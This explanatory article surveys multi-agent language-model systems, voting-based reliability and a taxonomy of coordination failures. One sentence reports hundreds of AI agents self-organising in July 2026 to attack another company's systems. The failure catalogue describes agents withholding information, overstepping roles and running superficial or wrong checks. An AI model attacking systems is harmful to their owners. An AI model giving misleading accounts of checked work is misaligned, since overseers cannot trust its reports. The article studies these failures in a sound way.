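# Coordination failures in groups of language-model copies

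## What a group of model copies is and how it is organised

A group of language-model copies is a set of AI agents that run the same model and work on the same task. Companies use such groups to search the web, write software and, since 2026, attempt open problems in mathematics. Groups can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. In these coordination failures, two copies may do the same job while another job goes undone, or one copy may find a fact that another needs and never pass it on. These failures matter because an extra copy needs only the computing power to run it, so if groups worked well, anyone with enough computers could put a very large workforce on a problem.

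### Agents, copies and contexts

A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model does computation for every token, so developers measure how much computation a task takes in tokens. A model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, picks an action such as a web search, reads the result, and picks the next action.

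Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalise this loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The agent starts with a history h₀ that contains only the task. At step t it chooses an action from its history, aₜ = π(hₜ), where π stands for the model's way of deciding. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the program appends both to the history, so that hₜ₊₁ is hₜ followed by (aₜ, oₜ). When the history grows past a set limit, the program cuts it. What remains is the agent's context, which is the only information the agent has apart from what the model learned in training. In the system described in Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the limit is 200,000 tokens, and the main agent saves its plan to a separate memory so that the plan isn't lost when the history is cut.

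A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers set by training. Copies share these weights, so they have the same skills, general knowledge and bad habits. But each copy has its own context, the text it is currently working from. When one copy opens a file, the contents enter only that copy's context, and other copies lack the information unless they open the file too or receive a message about it. Human teams are nearly the reverse, because their members had different educations but usually attend the same meetings.

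Copies with identical weights can behave differently. Anthropic's engineers found that their agents acted differently from run to run even when the prompts were the same. Developers also make copies differ on purpose by giving them different instructions. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines an instructor agent as ρ(LLM, P_I) and an assistant agent as ρ(LLM, P_A), which are the same language model under two prompts. How much context two copies share at the start is also a choice. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, while a "forked" one, according to Anthropic's documentation, inherits the whole conversation so far. The fork and its parent diverge from the next step on.

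### Four arrangements

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a small program. The job has three natural parts: reading a file of sales, adding up the sales for each month and printing a table. She mentions in her request that the file's dates put the day first, so 3/4 means 3 April. Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four types by which agents can send messages to which, and what happens to the shopkeeper's remark about dates is different in each type.

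**Independent agents.** Three agents each receive the full request, including the remark about dates, and write the whole program without seeing the others' work. A final step merges the results. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues simply joined the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote, because they wanted to isolate the benefit of parallel work. A practical system might run all three programs and keep one that works.

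In an **orchestrator-worker** group, one agent reads the request, splits the job and sends each worker a written assignment. The worker that reads the file sees only its assignment and its own steps. If the orchestrator left out the remark about dates, that worker has to guess whether 3/4 falls in March or April. The workers cannot see or write to one another, and the orchestrator sees only what they send back, usually a result and a short explanation. Anthropic's research system works this way. Its engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish and cannot correct them in the meantime.

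When the agents are **peers who message each other**, all three see the request and agree on how to divide the work. The one that reads the file can say it will pass on each date as a year and a month, and the one that adds up can object. Each agent sees its own work and every message it has received, so messages take up a growing share of its context. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 3 with three agents to 4,950 with a hundred. Unless the agents arrange it, none of them is responsible for noticing that nobody has written the printing part.

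**In a mixture**, an orchestrator assigns the parts, and the workers can also write to each other. Claude Code's experimental "agent teams" feature works this way. According to Anthropic, one session acts as team lead, while the teammates work in their own context windows and message each other directly. According to the developer blog alexop.dev, teammates load the same project files as the lead but do not inherit its conversation. The shopkeeper's remark would therefore reach a teammate if someone had written it into a project file or an assignment, or if the teammate asked.

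Kim and colleagues measured how much overhead each arrangement adds compared with a single agent on the same task. It was 58 per cent for independent agents, 263 per cent for peers, 285 per cent for an orchestrator with workers and 515 per cent for the mixture.

### What the copies are for

Developers use the copies to repeat an attempt, divide a task or discuss an answer. The way the copies are arranged does not determine their purpose.

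Repetition is the simplest way to organise a group of copies. Every copy works on the same problem from the beginning, and the system then picks an answer by a vote, a test or some other rule. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro as examples. Both run several instances of a model on the same task. The copies don't need to know about one another, so they have nothing to coordinate, and any difficulty lies in choosing among their answers.

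Dividing a task among copies saves time and keeps each copy's context small. When Anthropic's engineers asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent searched the companies one by one and failed, while a lead agent that divided them among subagents succeeded. Someone has to divide such a job into parts that cover all of it without overlapping, and someone has to combine the results. More coordination is needed when one agent's work can affect another's. Epoch AI points out that the research subagents only gather information, so they cannot damage each other's work, whereas agents in Claude Code edit the same body of code and their changes can conflict. Programmers work around this by giving each agent its own working copy of the files and merging the changes later. Epoch AI expects the same problem with spreadsheets and design files.

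In a discussion, several copies propose answers, read one another's proposals and revise their own. The shopkeeper's three agents might argue over whether returned goods count as negative sales. The copies need to exchange their reasons faithfully and have some way to decide when they are finished. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. An orchestrator keeps the two separate because it directs the work and the workers report their findings. In a debate among peers, the messages that carry the arguments also determine what the copies do next.

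### From role-play to swarms

Frameworks from 2023 gave copies job titles. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired an "AI user" that gave instructions with an "AI assistant" that carried them out. In its main example, a stock trader directs a Python programmer to build a trading program. The assistant's prompt includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" because in early trials the assistant had started giving orders or had repeated its instructions back instead of following them, and some pairs had exchanged messages endlessly. An agent's failure to keep to its role is now called role confusion, and it was among the first coordination failures to be documented.

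ChatDev extended the pair to a whole software project. An instructor and an assistant talk through each step of design, coding and testing until they agree. Qian and colleagues passed only the agreed solution to the next phase because the models of the time could not hold all the conversations in context. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the conversation with documents. Its simulated company has a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, who write documents in fixed formats and post them to a shared pool. Each role collects the kinds of document it needs. Hong and colleagues compared free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a message changes a little with every retelling. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), built mostly at Microsoft Research, is a more general toolkit that lets developers define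 their own agents and conversations. One option is a group chat in which a manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts the reply to everyone.

The reported results were good. MetaGPT solved 85.9 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, at the first attempt. In ChatDev's comparison, 88 per cent of its programs ran, compared with 41 per cent of MetaGPT's and 36 per cent of those written by GPT-Engineer, which is a single agent. But each framework's developers ran these tests themselves, the exercises were short, and a program that runs may still do the wrong thing. MetaGPT's lead of only five percentage points over a single agent also suggests that the number of agents explains little by itself.

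By 2025, commercial products used delegation. In the research system that Anthropic described in June of that year, the lead agent typically starts three to five subagents at once. People still designed most of the organisation by hand. Early versions had created 50 subagents for simple questions, so the engineers specified in the prompt how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

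In 2026 the groups became much larger, and developers let the models do more of the organising. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator trained by trial and error to decide when to create subagents and what to give them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites the company's figures of up to 100 subagents for that model and up to 300 for its successor. Such systems are called swarms, though usage varies. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, reserves "agent swarm" for a hierarchy in which one orchestrator creates its subagents during the run, possibly from different models. The newsletter Understanding AI uses the word for large groups, made up mostly of clones, that create their own structure as the task requires. This looser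 definition fits the hundreds of OpenAI agents that organised themselves into teams in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems.

The largest swarm reported so far worked on mathematics. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid motion and credited it to about 10,000 agents running at the same time. The agents were split into groups and could message others in their own group. According to OpenAI, they sent 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and arrived at the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used another AI tool to collect useful insights from each group and share them with the others. OpenAI says it also checked the proof in Lean,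 a language in which a computer can verify each step. The International Business Times reported that, at the time of the announcement, nobody had verified the result independently and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it.

### The question

When an agent works on a long task, an early mistake stays in its context and affects later steps. Anthropic's engineers warn that without safeguards even minor system failures "can be catastrophic for agents". If such problems often make one agent fail at long tasks, can a group of agents succeed?

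Optimists argue that unreliable copies can be reliable as a group, because repeated attempts, votes and checks can remove errors faster than the copies make them. Sceptics reply that the group fails even when its members are capable, since much of the trouble arises when agents divide the work and hand it to one another, and researchers have catalogued many kinds of failure at these points. Others, including Epoch AI, regard cooperation as a skill that models will learn once developers train them to work with other agents and stop scripting the teamwork by hand.

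## The case that unreliable copies can add up to a reliable whole

Engineers have long built dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. For example, a memory chip occasionally flips a bit, but the computer stores extra bits that let it find and correct the error. Optimists expect the same approach to work for groups of language-model copies. They draw on a theorem about juries from 1785 and a theory of faulty machines from 1952. Since November 2025 they have also cited an experiment in which copies of a small model carried out more than a million steps without a mistake.

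### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's error doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

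If five voters decide independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, where 10 is the number of ways to choose the three. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The majority is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 31.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than any single voter.

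| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% |

Adding two voters to a group changes the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. This sometimes corrects a wrong decision and sometimes spoils a right one, in the ratio p to 1 − p. At 70 per cent, seven decisions are corrected for every three spoiled, and at 40 per cent, four are corrected for every six spoiled, which is why size helps in one column and hurts in the other.

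Questions put to a language model usually have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote by being the most common, even without a majority. If copies give the right answer 40 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 10 per cent of the votes, and a large group will almost always choose correctly.

A vote among five can also stop once three agree, because the other two can't change the outcome. With two options and voters who are right 70 per cent of the time, stopping early takes 3.9 votes on average and gives the same decisions as counting all five. *EMS* (2026) builds on this by choosing which agents to ask first.

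### Repeated tries

More attempts can help even when the right answer is too rare to win a vote. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A copy that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90 per cent chance in 22. If it succeeds only one time in a hundred, it still has a 95 per cent chance in 300 attempts.

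But the formula counts a success even if nobody notices it among the failures. Someone who receives 300 business plans, one of them excellent, still has to find it. Repeated tries are therefore most useful when a test can show whether each one succeeded, as when a program must produce known outputs or a computer can check a proof line by line. OpenAI says it used line-by-line computer checking to verify its agents' proof about fluid motion.

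The test has to be very good when successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, and the test accepts all of them but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random will be wrong about half the time.

### Von Neumann's faulty machines

Condorcet's jurors vote only once, but in a computer each result feeds into the next, so errors can accumulate. John von Neumann addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), lectures given at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. He imagined a machine made of simple parts, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. Without correction, such a machine gradually loses its information. If a memory circuit has a 1 per cent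 chance of flipping its contents in each cycle, then after 100 cycles the contents are right only 57 per cent of the time.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a machine and feed their outputs into a part that passes on the majority. If each output is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority part can fail as well, so the final error is

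η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1 per cent, inputs that are wrong 10 per cent of the time produce an output that is wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. A second round of tripling and voting lowers the error rate to 1.4 per cent, and with further rounds it settles just above 1 per cent. Long computations can then keep a steady error rate. If ε is one sixth or more, however, every round moves the output's error rate closer to 50 per cent.

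This remedy triples the number of parts with each step in the chain, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts. Since von Neumann couldn't arrange every part of an arbitrary machine so favourably, his full proof for tripling also required ε to be below 0.73 per cent. The answer also can't be more reliable than the last part that handles it.

His second remedy, multiplexing, removes that last limit. Every signal travels on a bundle of N lines. If at least 93 per cent of the lines are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7 per cent are on, it means "no". After each operation, extra parts mix the lines at random, compare them and push the bundle back towards whichever extreme it was near. This works for any ε below about 1.07 per cent if the bundles are large enough. With ε at 0.5 per cent, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines fails about 3 per cent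 of the time, while with 10,000 lines it fails a few times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run eight hours between errors.

Von Neumann had shown that a machine of any size can be reliable if its parts are good enough and fail independently, but he was dissatisfied with both conditions. In the lectures he called it "a good deal more realistic" to assume that malfunctions depend on one another, and he warned that a machine that feeds its outputs back into itself may store a mistake and keep repeating it. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was also unhappy at having to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Later theorists still relied on large numbers of parts. Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation with unreliable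 components "must use massive parallelism", because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it.

Copies of a language model have an advantage over von Neumann's parts because an ordinary computer program can count their votes and, for practical purposes, never miscounts. With two possible answers, each copy therefore only has to be right more than half the time, whereas von Neumann's parts had to work at least five times in six.

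### Early votes among language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent applied majority voting to language models in *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024). They asked a model the same question up to 40 times and took the most common answer. They called each response an agent, although most were single answers to a prompt, with no tools and no loop. Two programs rarely match word for word, so for programming exercises they chose the program whose text was most similar to all the others.

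On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Llama2-13B's accuracy rose from 35 to 59 per cent. Llama2-70B, a model about five times its size, scored 54 per cent with a single answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 73 to 85 per cent, close to GPT-4's 88. Gains were smaller on other tasks, at 6 to 10 percentage points on harder mathematics, 4 to 9 on programming, and 1 to 4 on a task that required tracking a chess position.

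Voting improved Llama2-13B's accuracy even though the model was right only 35 per cent of the time on average. That would be impossible with two options and the same chance of being right on every question. But on arithmetic problems the wrong votes can be split among many answers, and the average can include some questions the model usually gets right and others it almost never does. Voting makes it nearly always right on the first kind and doesn't help on the second. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches a limit, which is the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

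Li and colleagues also found that plain voting matched or beat more elaborate methods in most cases. When copies of either Llama2 model debated the programming exercises, they solved none. The researchers blamed the noise that entered each program when a copy drew on the others' answers. Copies that vote without seeing one another's answers avoid this problem.

*Aviary* (2024) extended voting to agents that used tools over many steps to answer multiple-choice scientific questions. Voting raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two sets of questions, after the researchers removed runs that failed or ended in "unsure". On one set, a group of agents built on a small, 8-billion-parameter model did better than a single agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) repeated the Tencent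 method with up to 25 samples. Voting improved the models' performance on math problems, but they still did worse on adversarial inputs.

### A million steps without an error

In all these experiments the copies voted on a finished answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant's AI laboratory, had copies vote on every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. According to Meyerson and colleagues, leading models in earlier tests usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. The new experiment used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

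The MAKER system first cuts the task into the smallest possible steps. Each agent makes a single move, using a prompt that contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns its move and the resulting position, and a program passes both to the next agent. No agent sees the long history of the game, so that history can't confuse it. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

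MAKER then votes on the step by asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is only one possible wrong answer, and each vote is right with probability p. Swapping "right" and "wrong" in any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two sequences are the same length, but the first has k more right votes, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This holds for every such pair, so the odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))^k. At p = 99 per cent and k = 3, they are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1.

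The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If each vote is 99 per cent likely to be right, requiring a lead of 2 votes leaves practically no chance of a flawless run of a million steps, because about 100 steps would go wrong. A lead of 3 gives about a 36 per cent chance, and a lead of 4 about 99 per cent. The average number of votes per step is roughly k/(2p − 1), where k is the lead and p is the accuracy of each vote, so raising the lead from 3 to 4 raises the average only from 3.1 votes to 4.1. Each further vote of lead allows a task 99 times as long at about the same risk. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s.

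Voting this way depends on the steps being small. If an agent were responsible for 1,000 moves and got each one right 99 per cent of the time, only about one attempt in 23,000 would get every move right. The copies would almost never produce two matching answers to count. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

The last part of the method discards suspect responses before they count as votes. MAKER rejects any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again. The researchers had noticed that a confused agent tends to reason in circles. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for short answers.

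Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and used the formula to estimate what each would cost. The open-source model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest estimate, but they used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning before it answers. It was the cheapest proprietary model for this task, and OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one that hosted gpt-oss-20B. Reasoning models with higher prices would have cost more in total even if they had never made a mistake. With k set to 3, the system made at least three calls for every move, more than three million in all, and solved the puzzle without an error. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third vote, as expected from the theory.

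### Plans, answers and independence

The experiment is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long chain of simple steps on course, but most work is not like the Towers of Hanoi. The researchers gave every agent a strategy that reduces the puzzle to two rules. If the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The researchers had also decided what counted as a step, so the agents only had to follow instructions that a programmer could write as a few lines of code.

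Meyerson and colleagues reply that they designed the experiment this way to measure whether models can carry out a plan separately from whether they can invent one. They also tried a version in which the models divide the problem themselves. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each half until the pieces are small enough to solve. Agents also vote on the answers and how to combine them. This system got a perfect score on multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. That answers part of the objection, because nobody gave the models the split. But schoolbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, and models are trained on many of them. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that cannot be broken up this way, or where finding a way to do so would take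 too much computation.

The puzzle also had one right answer at each step, which let a program count identical answers. Two good bridge designs are unlikely to be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, group answers by similarity in meaning. Either way, the counting is no longer perfectly reliable. If one model makes the final choice, von Neumann's limit applies again, and the result can't be more reliable than that model.

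Patel and colleagues, who work for the software company Lyzr, limit the claim to steps that have a single right output and can be checked objectively. Many office tasks may contain such steps, such as copying an amount from an invoice. For other work, a defender can point out that most jobs do not require flawless execution, and Meyerson and colleagues accept that many large tasks can succeed despite a few errors. But a group that cannot tell whether two answers agree cannot use voting to remove even the serious errors.

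The arithmetic also depends on the copies' errors being independent. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if the same evidence misleads them. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. Copies of a model share their training and often their prompt, so a question that misleads one may mislead them all.

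The million-step run contained a near miss of this kind. At step 10,241, the disks on one peg were listed from bottom to top, from disk 14 to disk 2. Some copies took disk 14 to be on top and made an illegal move, and it took 18 votes for the right answer to pull ahead by three. The mistaken copies also disagreed about the resulting position, which helped the right answer by splitting the wrong votes. If copies were right only 40 per cent of the time on some step and the rest agreed on one wrong answer, the right answer would have a 23 per cent chance of winning with a required lead of 3. Raising the required lead to 6 would reduce that chance to 8 per cent, so a single step like that would probably have ruined the run.

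Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same step twice. In the full experiment, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on far more steps when the program accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting. Discarding the suspect responses removed some of these double errors, and the researchers think this may be critical on long tasks. They also propose using different models for different roles and rewording the prompt between votes, so that the same phrase doesn't cause every copy to fail. Patel and colleagues have models from several companies vote on the same step. They calculate that if errors are independent, five voters that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time bring the error down to about 0.1 per cent. Mixing models makes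 independence more plausible, but the group then no longer consists of copies.

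## The case that the organisation fails even when its members are able

The copies that solved the Towers of Hanoi barely had to work together, because an ordinary program carried the results from one to the next. Agents in most multi-agent systems, by contrast, have to keep to a role, tell the others what they find and recognise when the job is done. A group can fail at these things even if each member does its own part well, just as a hospital with good doctors can lose a patient's test results.

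In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 1,600 runs, sorted the failures into 14 kinds and attributed many of them to how people had organised the groups of models. They conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are skilled, as happens in human organisations.

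### Reading the traces

A trace is the full record of what the agents in one run wrote and did. Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, began with 150 traces from five open-source systems. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate software companies, and in a third, HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code. The fourth is a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems, built with the toolkit AG2 (formerly AutoGen), and the fifth is the researchers' own group of agents, which operates imitations of everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and six experts each spent over 20 hours reading them.

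The experts used a method called grounded theory. They labelled whatever they saw go wrong, without a list of expected failures, compared the labels across traces and stopped when further traces produced nothing new. An early workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 kinds of failure in four groups. The current version has 14 in three groups, so its percentages don't correspond one to one with earlier figures.

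Such a list is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. In each of three rounds, three annotators separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases where two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. Two people who each mark a failure in a random 15 per cent of traces will agree 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5 per cent of the time. Their kappa is about 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. The annotators averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high. But by the end they had spent about ten hours settling their differences, and a newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them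 less.

Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label traces at scale, giving it each trace, the definitions and some examples. On traces that humans had also labelled, o1 agreed with them 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77 per cent of the failures the humans had marked, but the humans had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

The final collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, but 1,357 of them came from ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. The data therefore cover models of the GPT-4o generation, which far more capable models have since replaced.

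### Fourteen kinds of failure

The percentages in the table add up to 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. One run could contain several failures.

| Group | Failure | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Step repetition | An agent repeats work that it has already finished | 15.7% |
| System design | Unaware of when to stop | Agents carry on when they should end the conversation | 12.4% |
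| System design | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| System design | Lost history | An agent loses recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its assigned part | 1.5% |
| Between agents | Reasoning and action differ | An agent reaches one conclusion and acts on another | 13.2% |
| Between agents | Derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
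| Between agents | No request for clarification | An agent guesses when it should ask | 6.8% |
| Between agents | Conversation reset | Agents start a dialogue again for no reason | 2.2% |
| Between agents | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| Between agents | Withheld information | An agent fails to pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
| Verification | Incorrect check | An agent checks the work and misses or misjudges an error | 9.1% |
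| Verification | Missing or incomplete check | Agents leave out some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| Verification | Premature ending | Agents stop before they have met the goal | 6.2% |

System design accounts for 44 per cent of the failures. Cemri and colleagues attribute these largely to choices developers make before a run, such as unclear prompts or missing rules. In one AG2 trace, a question about ribbon for gift bows omitted the ribbon's length. The assistant correctly replied that it couldn't solve the problem, but its partner kept repeating the same instruction to continue.

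Role confusion, which CAMEL's developers had already encountered in 2023, also belongs to this group. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. In a HyperAgent trace, a "navigator" agent was supposed to find the code behind a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It found the code and went beyond its role by working out a possible fix, but didn't include it in its report to the planner.

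Role confusion accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the failures, and its frequency depends heavily on the model. The researchers ran ChatDev 100 times with each of the two open models. Role confusion appeared in 45 runs with CodeLlama but only 4 with Qwen2.5-Coder, which is larger and newer.

Failures between agents make up 32 per cent of the failures. In one trace from the simulated apps, the agent in charge of the phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor, which held the user's login details. The supervisor didn't request it, and the logins kept failing.

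Withheld information has the smallest share, at 0.85 per cent, but this may be an undercount. In another HyperAgent trace, the navigator found the cause of a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It wrote a repair but sent the planner only the location of the code and some excerpts, so the planner began looking for a repair itself. This is much like the Matplotlib case, but the researchers labelled it a mismatch between reasoning and action, a category with a share of 13 per cent.

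The remaining 24 per cent are failures of verification. When MetaGPT's agents wrote a chess program, an early version had movement rules only for pawns, with a comment that rules for the other pieces would follow. The tests checked that a knight or a bishop could make a legal move but not that the program rejected illegal ones. Cemri and colleagues found many such superficial checks, even where agents had been prompted to check thoroughly. Some agents checked only whether a program compiled.

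An agent can also check correct work and still reject it. In one problem, a painter needs 7 hours per room and has finished 5 of 12 rooms. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained, then reviewed another agent's correct answer of 49. It objected that the calculation should be 84 − 35 = 49, not 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and kept its own answer of 14.

Many of these failures could also happen to an agent working alone, which can repeat a step, break a requirement, lose part of its history or check its work badly. Only three of the definitions depend on how an agent deals with others in the group: disobeying a role, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they account for 4.25 per cent of the failures. That probably underestimates coordination trouble, since the Pylint trace shows that such trouble can be labelled as something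 else. But the data don't show that most of the failures arise because there are several agents.

### Failure rates and redesigns

Cemri and colleagues report failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent for the systems they studied. These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because each ran on different tasks and a system's success can vary widely with the task. ChatDev, for example, succeeded on 25 per cent of a set of 32 small programs, such as a chess game and a body-mass calculator, but on 89.6 per cent of HumanEval's short programming exercises.

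The researchers' main evidence for the role of organisation is that success rose when they changed the organisation and kept the same model. They first rewrote ChatDev's role descriptions so that only a senior agent could end a discussion and testers had to look for unusual cases. Success on the 32 programs rose from 25 to 34.4 per cent. In a second redesign, the agents kept revising until the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, up to a maximum number of rounds. Success then reached 40.6 per cent.

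However, ChatDev's successes rose only from 8 of the 32 programs to 11 and then to 13. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of the improvement, and 19 programs still failed after the better redesign. On HumanEval the gains were under two percentage points.

The tests with AG2 were larger, with 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. A clearer prompt with a section on checking raised accuracy by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that prompt told the assistant to verify its solution step by step, which might help a single agent just as much. Replacing the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier is a better test of organisation. It raised accuracy by a similar amount with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

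### Symptoms and causes

A label records a mistake in a run, but the run might have failed without it. To show that the mistake caused the failure, researchers would have to correct it, continue the run from that point and see whether it succeeded. Cemri and colleagues didn't do this, but they compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT and found labelled mistakes in both. ChatDev made incorrect checks in 20 per cent of successful runs and 25 per cent of failed ones. MetaGPT broke task requirements in 33 per cent of successful runs and 17 per cent of failed ones. Withheld information and not knowing when to stop appeared only in failed runs. The comparisons involved few runs, however, and some of the differences probably reflect only one or two.

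Later data show a clearer difference for verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to investigations by newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66 per cent of failed traces contained an incorrect check, compared with 14 per cent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 per cent for Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checks therefore persisted in the newer models and were associated with failure. They could still be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, because a checker can miss an error only when there is one.

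The runs with open models allow a rough comparison between the effects of the model and the organisation. Each combination of model and framework had 100 runs.

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded with Qwen2.5-Coder | 293 | 213 |
| Failures recorded with CodeLlama | 801 | 580 |

Switching from the weaker model to the stronger one cut the total by a factor of 2.7 in both frameworks. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut it by a factor of only 1.4 with either model. This seems to count against the claim that organisation matters most, although the two models differ greatly in size and the two frameworks have much in common.

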